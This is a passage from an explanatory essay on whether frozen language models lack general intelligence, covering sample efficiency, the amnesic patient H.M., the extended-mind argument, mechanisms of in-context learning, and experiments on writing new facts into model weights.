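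Chen and colleagues reject even the requirement that a general intelligence learn efficiently. Critics often say that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. In a reply quoted by Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. Johnson reports that, more generally, they see speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

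This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks slow learning makes a skill less real, but the example covers only one skill. Someone who wanted a teammate for a completely new game would prefer the master who needed only a year, which is Chollet's point.

The reply is also a defence of slow learning, but the objection to frozen models is that they stop learning. Either chess master can lose to an unfamiliar opening, study it and be ready for it next time. A frozen model is closer to a master who can never learn another opening. That player would be as good as the others today, but probably not in five years, once opponents had prepared for the same few lines.

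### How much data people and models need

Elisa Freschi, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, objects that the chess example hides how large the difference is. An infant learns to speak from very little language. Freschi thinks the easiest explanation is that babies recognise patterns, while language models rely on the sheer amount of data.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the amount of language that people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as the person takes in, and 200 trillion is a million times as many.

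Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done most of a child's training in advance. It has about three billion letters, which comes to 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored that much knowledge in the genome, though it could have supplied a good way of learning and the drives that direct that learning.

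A child also sees, hears and touches things, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that the senses bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. According to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the total could match or exceed the trillions in a model's training data. Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody has a good way to convert sight into tokens. Patel also argues, more convincingly, that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so its volume can't matter very much.

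Then there is the size of the brain, which has 100 trillion or more connections. Larger models do learn more from the same data, but a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law limits how much this can explain. It gives a model's loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For a given amount of computing, the loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*ᵅ equals β*B*/*D*ᵝ. In the original fit α was 0.34 and β was 0.28, which makes the size term 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big for the same loss. That allows it to use less data by a factor of 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, and the gap he is trying to explain is at least 50,000. The formula may not hold so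 far beyond the models it was fitted to, but on current evidence a bigger network of the same kind would not learn like a child.

A stronger explanation, given in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, is that people rarely learn anything from scratch. The paper describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple platform game and then disguised its objects, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders or monsters like monsters. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Likewise, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

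The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts this about driving but replies, in the comments on the same post, that no existing algorithm could do the same. He says nobody can take a general-purpose learning system, let it spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. The post's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance to the more modest claim that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. EfficientZero V2 is a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment. It beat the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, but did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward.

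Prior knowledge does not explain everything, because models that have finished their basic training still need a lot of data to learn each further skill. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for tasks like polishing a Word document. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, and a trained model can sometimes do the same if the documentation is in its context. The two sides are describing different processes. Models learn slowly when training changes their weights and quickly from their context, but they keep only what they learn through training, whereas people can learn something quickly and still know it a year later.

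Patel himself doubts that inefficient training matters much for common office work, since a company can spread the cost over billions of uses. The data comparison is evidence that training is a poor way to learn by Chollet's standard, but it does not show that a system must keep learning after training to be generally intelligent.

### The patient H.M.

The case of Henry Molaison, the best-known patient in the study of memory, bears more directly on this question. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which is needed for forming new memories. The operation left Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, able to form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for decades and had to introduce herself each time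 they met. Yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test after the operation, compared with 104 before it, and nobody denied that he had general intelligence.

In the Daily Nous comments, David Duffy uses this kind of case to defend language models. He compares their failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by a lack of vitamin B1, and says that such a deficit does not rule out general intelligence.

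H.M. and a frozen model are closely alike in some ways. H.M. kept his language and most of what he had learned before the operation, though he lost memories from some of the years just before it. His working memory was good enough for conversation, and he could hold a number in mind for as long as he kept repeating it. A frozen model also has a large store of old knowledge and a temporary record of what is happening now.

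But H.M. had not stopped learning altogether. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. He could later draw a floor plan of the house he had moved into after the operation, and he learned a little about people who had become famous since. *Real AGI* similarly notes that patients with severe amnesia can use new knowledge if they meet it often enough. By contrast, using a frozen model does not change its weights, however often a user repeats something.

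H.M. could still learn skills such as mirror-drawing, so his case does not prove that a mind with no lasting learning can be intelligent. For that, we have to imagine a patient who had lost the ability to learn skills as well. Mirror-drawing had little to do with why people thought H.M. intelligent, so most people would probably still call this patient intelligent after an hour's conversation, and there is no obvious reason to say they would be wrong.

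H.M. could reason, understand jokes and do crosswords, but he could not get to know a new colleague or manage a project for a month, and he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. A great many of those tasks depend on memory, so someone in H.M.'s position might well fail such a definition despite having general intelligence in the sense that psychologists test for. The argument from amnesia therefore counts against the claim that intelligence itself requires lasting learning, but not against definitions that require the full range of human abilities, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

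### Otto's notebook

H.M. relied on other people to remember things for him, and an AI system can rely on its notes. Whether the notes count as part of the system is a version of an older philosophical question. In *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga knew where the museum was before she thought about it, Otto also knew before he opened the notebook, because it serves the same purpose as her memory.

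They do not extend this to every book a person could consult. Otto always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily, trusts what he finds without checking it, and wrote the information there because he had accepted it. An AI system's notes can meet these conditions if the harness searches them in every conversation and the model relies on what comes back. A note is not easy to access if the search misses it, as it might for the Brandt subsidiary with another name. By this standard, some assistants' notes count as memory, while other assistants consult theirs too seldom for them to count.

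Hendrycks and colleagues reject this way of crediting a system. They call long contexts and external search "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness and so looks more general than it is. A long context takes a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated material. They argue that search hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what is in its weights and has no store of its own experience that it can keep updating. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) suggest durable weight updates as a remedy. They expect this to require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but not a completely new approach to AI.

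Most of these complaints are about how well the workarounds perform, which tests can settle. If a system with notes did a job for a year as well as a person, it would be hard to argue that its memory was an illusion. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that a real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train and attach to a model without changing the original weights. An adapter is separate from the original network too, so separateness alone can't disqualify a notebook. The important difference is that an adapter affects how the model handles everything it reads, while a note helps only if the system finds it and the lesson can be put into words. Otto can look up an address in his notebook, but he couldn't learn to recognise a forged painting from it.

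### Which system is on trial?

People who disagree about whether "the AI" learns often mean different things by the term, either the weights alone or the weights together with a harness and notes. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post, calls the models of that month "minimum viable AGI" even though they lacked full continual learning, and attributes some of their limits to their harnesses. A commenter on the post thinks agents that update their own notes and skill files already have a weak form of continual learning, and compares a group of such agents, with one supervising the rest, to the processes in a human brain.

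Judging a model together with its surrounding software is reasonable, since nobody uses the weights alone. But the argument has to be about the same combination throughout. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserves its reasoning, and someone who cites that score can't also credit Astra with the achievements of an agent that has a different harness and a year of notes. The AGI Society's warning about combining the feats of several systems applies even when those systems share the same weights.

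We could also judge the series of released models instead of a single model. GPT-5 can do things that GPT-4 could not, and Astra can do more still, so the series as a whole keeps learning and has adapted to a changing world. Judging the series is close to Chollet's view that the intelligent system includes the process that does the training. But that process also includes people, who supply much of the intelligence that keeps the series up to date. OpenAI's staff decide what the next model should learn, and experts write many of the examples it learns from.

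## How does a model learn from its context, and does that count as learning?

The case against frozen models is weaker if their use of context counts as learning. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its context, with no change to its weights. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues originally defined it in 2020 as the ability to use knowledge from training to "infer and perform a new task" from a few examples or instructions. "Infer" could mean that the model learns the task, or only that it recognises a task it already knew. Researchers still disagree about which is closer to the truth.

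### How a model copies from its context

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads. Each head forms its own queries, so different heads can pick out different things in the earlier text. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in all. Each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values.

Some attention heads are induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a contract mentions a firm called Halvorsen Dray, and several pages later the text reaches "Halvorsen" again. When the model first processed "Dray", a head in an early layer recorded that the previous token was "Halvorsen". At the second "Halvorsen", the induction head's query matches that record, so most of its attention goes to "Dray". The head then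 copies "Dray", making it the likely next token. The model can thus predict a name it never saw in training by applying a copying procedure stored in its weights to the text in its context.

Most tasks need more than exact matches. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a dozen sentences, with the made-up label "foo" after each pleasant sentence and "bar" after each unpleasant one. The prompt ended with a new, unlabelled sentence. Nothing in training connects "foo" with pleasant sentences, so the model had to get the pairing from the examples.

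In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, into the position of the label that follows it. Each label then works like a dictionary entry that the model can look up by class. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as induction heads that match a class of sentence instead of a token. About two dozen other heads counteract the most recent label, which would otherwise have too much influence.

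To check this account, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one place and moved internal activations from one into the other. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout reversed the answer, and 86% of this effect in Qwen3-4B passed through the attention values at the label positions in nine of the upper layers. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping the labels the same, cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, and roughly four-fifths of that effect passed through the attention keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

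These experiments cover only two-way labelling with up to twelve examples in small models. But they show that the model acquires from the prompt which label goes with which class. They also show that it could already distinguish pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones before it received any examples.

Ordinary text seems to encourage this ability. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists three properties of training data that help: words come in bursts, many are rare, and the same word can mean different things in different contexts. All three make what a model has just read more useful for predicting what comes next.

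### Recognising a task or learning one

One theory is that training gives a model a large repertoire of tasks, and the examples in the context only tell it which one to perform. The model behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule:

*P*(task | examples) ∝ *P*(examples | task) × *P*(task)

Suppose there are two possible rules for a list of yes/no labels, a common one with a prior probability of 99% and an unusual one with 1%. The unusual rule is correct, so it predicts every label, while the common rule gets each label right half the time. Every example doubles the odds in favour of the unusual rule. After ten examples the odds have gone from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or about ten to one. This would explain why a model needs so few examples, since it only has to choose between rules it already has. It also implies that a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero, however many examples the user provides.

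In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that a model can efficiently pick up tasks from its context if its training data was a mixture of such tasks. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. However, they assume this mixture, so their proof does not show that real models can only identify tasks.

Some trained networks seem to do more. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do linear regression from examples in its context. Even on prompts that differed from its training prompts, for instance in the scale of the numbers, the network's errors stayed close to those of least squares, the standard statistical method. The network cannot have stored every possible line, so it must have learned a general way of fitting lines.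 If linear regression still counts as a single task that the network recognises, then "recognising a task" includes running a learning procedure on new data.

Whether a network recognises or learns may also depend on how much training it has had. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied regression with kernel machines, which are simpler and easier to analyse than neural networks. As the training data grew, these machines first found a solution that worked on new tasks, then replaced it with one tailored to the tasks in their training set. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorised one, and they found signs that transformers memorise tasks in a similar way. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) finds that in-context learning in language models generalises beyond memorised text but still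 depends on how often particular tokens occur, whereas a fully abstract procedure would not.

### Training that never takes place

A rival theory is that, while reading the examples, the model does something equivalent to gradient descent, the method developers use in training to adjust weights in small steps. The equivalence is exact for a simplified kind of attention that multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results.

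Suppose a model sees two examples of an unknown rule, in which 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 6, and must predict what goes with 4. One step of gradient descent on *y* = *wx*, starting at *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.2, moves *w* to 0.2 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 3, so the prediction is 12. Simplified attention multiplies 4 by each earlier input, which gives 4 and 8. It then multiplies these by the earlier answers, 3 and 6, and adds the results to get 60. Scaling by 0.2 also gives 12, but no weight has changed. The step size of 0.2 fits these examples exactly, and with another step size both methods would give the same wrong answer.

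Real attention is more complicated, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a related result that applies to it. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into a further layer with weights *W*. Let *A* be the attention output for a token without the context, and Δ*A* what the context adds. The effect of the context on that layer is then the same as if someone had removed the context and changed the weights by

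change = (*W*·Δ*A*)·*A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖²

Multiplying the change by *A* shows why. Since *A*ᵀ*A* equals ‖*A*‖², the two cancel and leave *W*·Δ*A*, which is exactly what the context contributed. Many matrices would give the same product, and the formula gives the smallest of them.

Suppose *W* doubles the first number in a pair and leaves the second alone, so that

*W* = [2 0; 0 1], *A* = (1, 0), Δ*A* = (0, 1)

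where the semicolon separates the rows. With the context, the attention output is *A* + Δ*A* = (1, 1), and *W* turns this into (2, 1). Without the context, the unchanged weights would give only (2, 0). For the other route, *W*·Δ*A* is (0, 1) and ‖*A*‖² is 1, so the change is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0):

change = [0 0; 1 0], *W* + change = [2 0; 1 1]

Applying the new weights to *A* = (1, 0) also gives (2, 1).

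The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. This makes it a very restricted kind of update, though developers have used changes of this form to edit individual facts in a model. The change is also temporary. Dherin and colleagues call it implicit because the computer never calculates it. The model processes its context in the usual way, and the result is the same as if the weights had changed.

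The change also depends on the token. Suppose that for another token *A* is (0, 1) and the context again adds (0, 1). With the context, the layer's output is *W*(0, 2) = (0, 2). The altered weights from the first example give (0, 1) instead, so this token needs a different change. In general, no single change to the weights can reproduce a context's effect exactly for every token. Dherin and colleagues found an approximate one for a small network doing regression by fitting one change to as many as 100 queries. The more queries they fitted it to, the better it worked on queries outside that set.

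The equivalence between a model's context and a change in its weights doesn't show that the model is learning, or that in-context learning is a form of weight training. The formula holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which learns nothing useful from its context. The weight changes can also be written as gradient descent, but that doesn't show learning either because, as Dherin and colleagues point out, any series of additive changes can be written that way.

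Their experiments are better evidence. They compared the implicit changes in a transformer trained on regression with real training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in much the same way and changed the weights in similar directions. This suggests that a trained model can use its context much as training uses data, at least for regression.

### A stricter test of learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition instead of a mechanism. It is a version of "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard idea in learning theory. A learner *f* has learned a task if, for new examples *E*,

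*P*(error of *f* on *E* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are both below one half. In words, the learner must probably make few mistakes. This must remain true when the new examples come from a different distribution from the ones it learned on. Nothing in the definition requires the learner to change its weights or keep what it learned, so in-context learning can qualify. Whether it does is a matter for experiment.

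de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. To limit the help from prior knowledge, the tasks used strings of symbols instead of ordinary language. Some prompts replaced the instructions with random words, so that only the examples were informative. Other runs shuffled the examples or drew the test items from increasingly different distributions. A random 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limited a system that had learned the true rule to about 95%.

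The table gives the best average accuracy across the models for some of the tasks, along with the best result from three conventional learning methods.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Tell whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |
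| Check a route through a maze | 63% | Not tested |
| Calculate a vending machine balance | 16% | Not tested |

Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people associate with in-context learning. With enough examples, the models did nearly as well with nonsense instructions as with sensible ones, which is good evidence that they were getting the rule from the examples. But performance varied widely even between tasks of similar formal difficulty, such as finding a pattern and checking a maze. It also tended to fall as the test items became less like the examples, especially when the models wrote out their reasoning first. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it.

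The comparison with conventional methods puts the language models at a disadvantage, because those methods had 2,000 training examples while the prompts held at most 100. Most of the conventional methods also got worse when the test distribution changed, so this weakness is not unique to learning from context. The usual definition of probably approximately correct learning does not require success on a new distribution.

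The models tested are also old, and each had to answer in a single call. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expects them to do better but remain inconsistent. Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the low scores on some of these tasks are not a permanent limit of in-context learning.

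### Forgetting inside a context

A model that learns from its context can also forget, even though the text is still there. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed what happens when one prompt contains examples of several tasks in a row. They used simplified attention and regression tasks, each with its own rule *w*. With many examples per task, the main error on task *t* is

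‖(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₜ)/*t* − *w*ₜ‖²

So the model uses the average of all the rules so far instead of the current one. If the first task's rule is to multiply by 1 and the second's is to multiply by 3, the model multiplies by 2. Its average squared error on the second task is (2 − 3)² = 1 for inputs of typical size 1. More examples of each task remove random error but not this error. If the two rules are similar, the average is close to both and the earlier examples can help.

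The same averaging damages what the model had learned about the first task. Before the second set of examples it would have multiplied by 1, and now it multiplies by 2. Li and colleagues therefore describe forgetting in a context as a change in how much the examples count, not a loss of information. In catastrophic forgetting in the weights, by contrast, the old examples are no longer available. Forgetting in a context may be easier to repair, since a harness can delete the distracting text or repeat the relevant part.

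They also tried this with a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt gave examples of judging whether a film review was positive, followed by examples of sorting news stories into four topics. Then they tested the model on reviews again. With one example of each task, accuracy on reviews fell from 93.4% to 47.2%, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. With 19 examples of each, it still fell from 92.2% to 53.6%, although the extra examples did stop the reviews from reducing accuracy on the news stories.

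This model was very small, and a stronger one might easily keep the two tasks apart. The regression theory also gives the model an unfair problem, because nothing in the final question shows which rule applies. A person given the same list of numbers might well use the most recent rule. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which rearranging the prompt and scheduling the tasks reduced forgetting, so the layout of a context matters as well as its length.

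### Could a long enough context replace changes to the weights?

If context can replace a weight change, a model with a very long context might never need new weights, but training it with a long context window may weaken its other abilities. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, with context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on general knowledge and language tests were highest with a window of about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer ones.

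Their explanation is that a model with the relevant information in its context has less need to store it in its weights. They found the same trade-off when they gave existing models further training on subjects such as law and economics. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the documents at test time supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were misleading or absent. The largest model in the book experiment had only 750 million weights, so the best window for a leading model may be very different. Still, training a model to use its context can leave it with less knowledge to interpret that context.

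Steven Byrnes, who doubted that any existing algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, also argues, more fundamentally, that a model cannot learn by imitation how to learn continually. His example uses a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error and changes its weights as it goes. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate such a program as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps, from random play to skill. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. If Byrnes is right, it will not go on improving for the next ten million moves until it finds strategies that the deep Q network never used.

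Byrnes thinks a frozen transformer imitating a teacher that learns will not continue the teacher's learning, even if every move fits in its context. The teacher improved because an algorithm changed its weights millions of times, with each change building on the ones before. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would eventually find and run the teacher's learning algorithm, but a real transformer is limited to what its fixed layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight change, but says that for millions of steps the only practical method is to run the learning algorithm itself.

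Byrnes makes the same point about people. A model may imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a subject in its training data. But he does not think it can imitate the process of spending years building a field that nobody has written about. If everything about linear algebra were removed from a model's training data and several textbooks on the subject were put in its context, Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Every sentence about eigenvectors assumes some understanding of matrices, and the model has to build up the whole chain of ideas again each time it produces a token. A student would struggle at first too, but after weeks of study her brain would have changed and the same sentences would make sense.

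### Can a model write its way around the limit?

A commenter replied that a model does not have to do all its learning in one pass through its layers. It can write down an explanation of a matrix, read that explanation later, and build on it. The processed form of the explanation in the key-value cache would then serve the same function as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the model's notes would be no different from the explanations already in the textbooks, so a model that can't understand the textbooks in one pass won't understand its notes either.

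The dispute is about how information moves through a transformer. A layer can use the lower layers' results for earlier tokens, but the top layer's result can get back to the bottom layer only as a token the model has written. Writing tokens lets the model carry out a very long series of steps, but each token passes back little information. A choice among 131,072 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the model's internal state for a token consists of thousands of numbers. Long notes can carry more, provided the ideas can be put into words that the lower layers can use quickly.

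The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, could teach it to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text, notice when one had failed, and try another. This is a good answer to the claim that more notes can never help, because textbooks aren't written for that model. But it doesn't show that the method would work for a whole new field, and the commenter agreed that current models are bad at it. The commenter also argued that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as reinventing linear algebra, since models already know most of the relevant subjects.

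Another exchange was about a modified design in which the first layer could read the last layer's results for the previous token. The fixed weights might only need to contain a procedure for learning, with the understanding of new concepts held in the temporary state. This is a possible reply to the objection that the weights themselves would still not understand those concepts. Induction heads already work this way on a small scale, since their weights contain no particular name. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough running state could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would run efficiently.

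Experiments have not yet settled the question. A commenter cited a study in which a network learned from the records of another program's training and then appeared to outperform it. Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably seen the other program's later, better play, which the graph did not show, and the commenter agreed. Byrnes compared the network to someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent and then wins in two with the same strategy, having learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn.

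One commenter built a small counterexample by training a recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step, to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning successfully up to step 100. So a network can learn a learning procedure by imitation and use it for longer than it saw in training. However, this procedure needs to track little more than a count and an average for each machine, whereas learning in a deep Q network changes millions of weights.

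Byrnes's argument is convincing for a frozen model that must keep improving without limit, but it is less clear at what point such a model would stop improving in practice. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it. In support of his argument, he noted that mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new concepts, but that observation predates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and should count for less now. Many jobs also do not require inventing a field. An accounts clerk who learns a new firm's habits mostly combines familiar ideas, which is the kind of learning that Gao and Gao observed on a tiny scale.

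His argument also leaves open whether AI systems can learn continually by other means. A system that regularly trained its weights on its own experience would count as a continual learner by his standard, though he doubts that language models could develop useful new concepts this way without outside help. Some commenters were more hopeful and pointed to methods such as Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a small set of extra weights.

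## What happens when new knowledge is written into a model's weights?

A system that trained its weights on its own experience could keep what it learned without rereading it. But a weight update can damage knowledge the model already had, and a model often can't use a fact in its weights as well as it uses the same fact in its context.

### One training step on one fact

Suppose developers train a finished model on the sentence "Brandt writes the day first in its dates". Take a single layer of the network, which turns a list of numbers *x* into the output *Wx*. The training software works out which way that output should have moved to make the right next token more likely. Call this direction *g*. One training step then changes the layer's weights to

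*W* + η · *g* · *x*ᵀ

where η is again the step size. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, like the implicit change that Dherin and colleagues derived for text in the context. This one stays in the weights after the text has gone.

The step also affects every other input. For an input *z*, the layer's output moves by

η · *g* · (*x*·*z*)

where *x*·*z* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the layer represents Brandt as (1, 1, 0), then *x*·*x* is 2. For another supplier, represented as (1, 0, 1), *x*·*z* is 1, so its output moves half as far in the direction meant for Brandt. An input of (0, 0, 1) has no overlap with Brandt and doesn't move at all. Overlap of this kind lets a model apply what it learns about one supplier to similar ones, but it is also why the model may misread their dates.

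Training a model on one new fact can damage what it has already learned, because the training includes no examples that would correct the damage and usually takes many steps in much the same direction. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues say in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that this makes small, narrow updates, such as learning a preference from one message, especially likely to harm a model's general abilities. Mixing in old material helps, but the amount needed grows as the model learns more.

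### Low-rank adapters

A cheaper way to update a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developers leave the original matrix *W* alone and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*

Here α sets the strength of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so developers train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. They can store these numbers in a separate file, called an adapter, and remove it to get the original model back. They can also merge the adapter into *W* permanently.

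A small adapter can have wide effects. The product *BA* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can alter all 16.8 million entries. The low rank only limits the shift in the layer's output to at most eight independent directions. When Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% if they trained all the weights and still fell by 71% if they used LoRA.

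### Trained on "A is B"

Even when an update succeeds, the model may be able to use the new fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 rewordings of each. They then gave the model a description and asked for the name. When the training sentences had put the description before the name, the largest model answered correctly 96.7% of the time. When they had put the name first, it scored 0% and assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

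Larger models, more data and training on other facts in both orders did not help. Yet a model such as GPT-4 could easily answer in either direction if the sentence was in its context. The model could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B" in context, but training on the sentence did not produce the same inference.

The likely reason is that training rewards the model for predicting later words from earlier ones. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington teaches the model to get from her name to the film, but the loss doesn't reward getting from the film to her name. When the sentence is in its context, the model can look back at both halves. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On a test where Llama scored 0%, GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem in *Reverse Training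 to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training on text with the word order reversed. They argue that trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not remove it, because so many facts are rare.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders appeared in the training data. For the same reason, a newer model that answers such questions well may still have the reversal curse, because its training data may just have included more facts in both orders.

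### Twenty facts in a row

A continual learner has to add each fact to weights that earlier facts have already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by teaching twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights. In the main experiment, they trained a new rank-16 adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before starting the next.

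One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked the model to state this fact. Others required the model to use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the correct conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient marking also accepted answers that stated the fact without drawing the conclusion.

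O'Neill and colleagues compared training on the same statement of a fact, repeated in two formats, with training on 24 varied examples per fact. Another AI model wrote the varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on a single fact, models trained only on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. They could often recite the fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was three or four points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact.

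After training on all twenty facts, the model that learned from repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, and the one that learned from varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the results were 3% and 37%. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the answers it gives when the fact is in its prompt. This preserved between 13% and 31%, depending on the version.

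They then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the two stages separately. The table shows the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

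Whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, and hardly at all on how it learned the original one, so teaching a fact well is not enough to protect it. However, training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more in total than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Varied examples may therefore protect older facts partly because they change the weights less.

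Some of the forgetting was a failure to retrieve the fact. When a model taught by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement. The older fact had left a trace, but about 69% of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues note that they did not recover the lost facts, so the trace may not be enough for the model to answer from.

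Their results also let us compare facts stored in the weights with facts given in context. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, the model answered about 46% of the questions that required it to use or combine the first nineteen. When O'Neill and colleagues put the facts back into the prompt, the same model answered 77% of such questions about all twenty. The model could still reason with the facts, but it did so far better when they were in the prompt.

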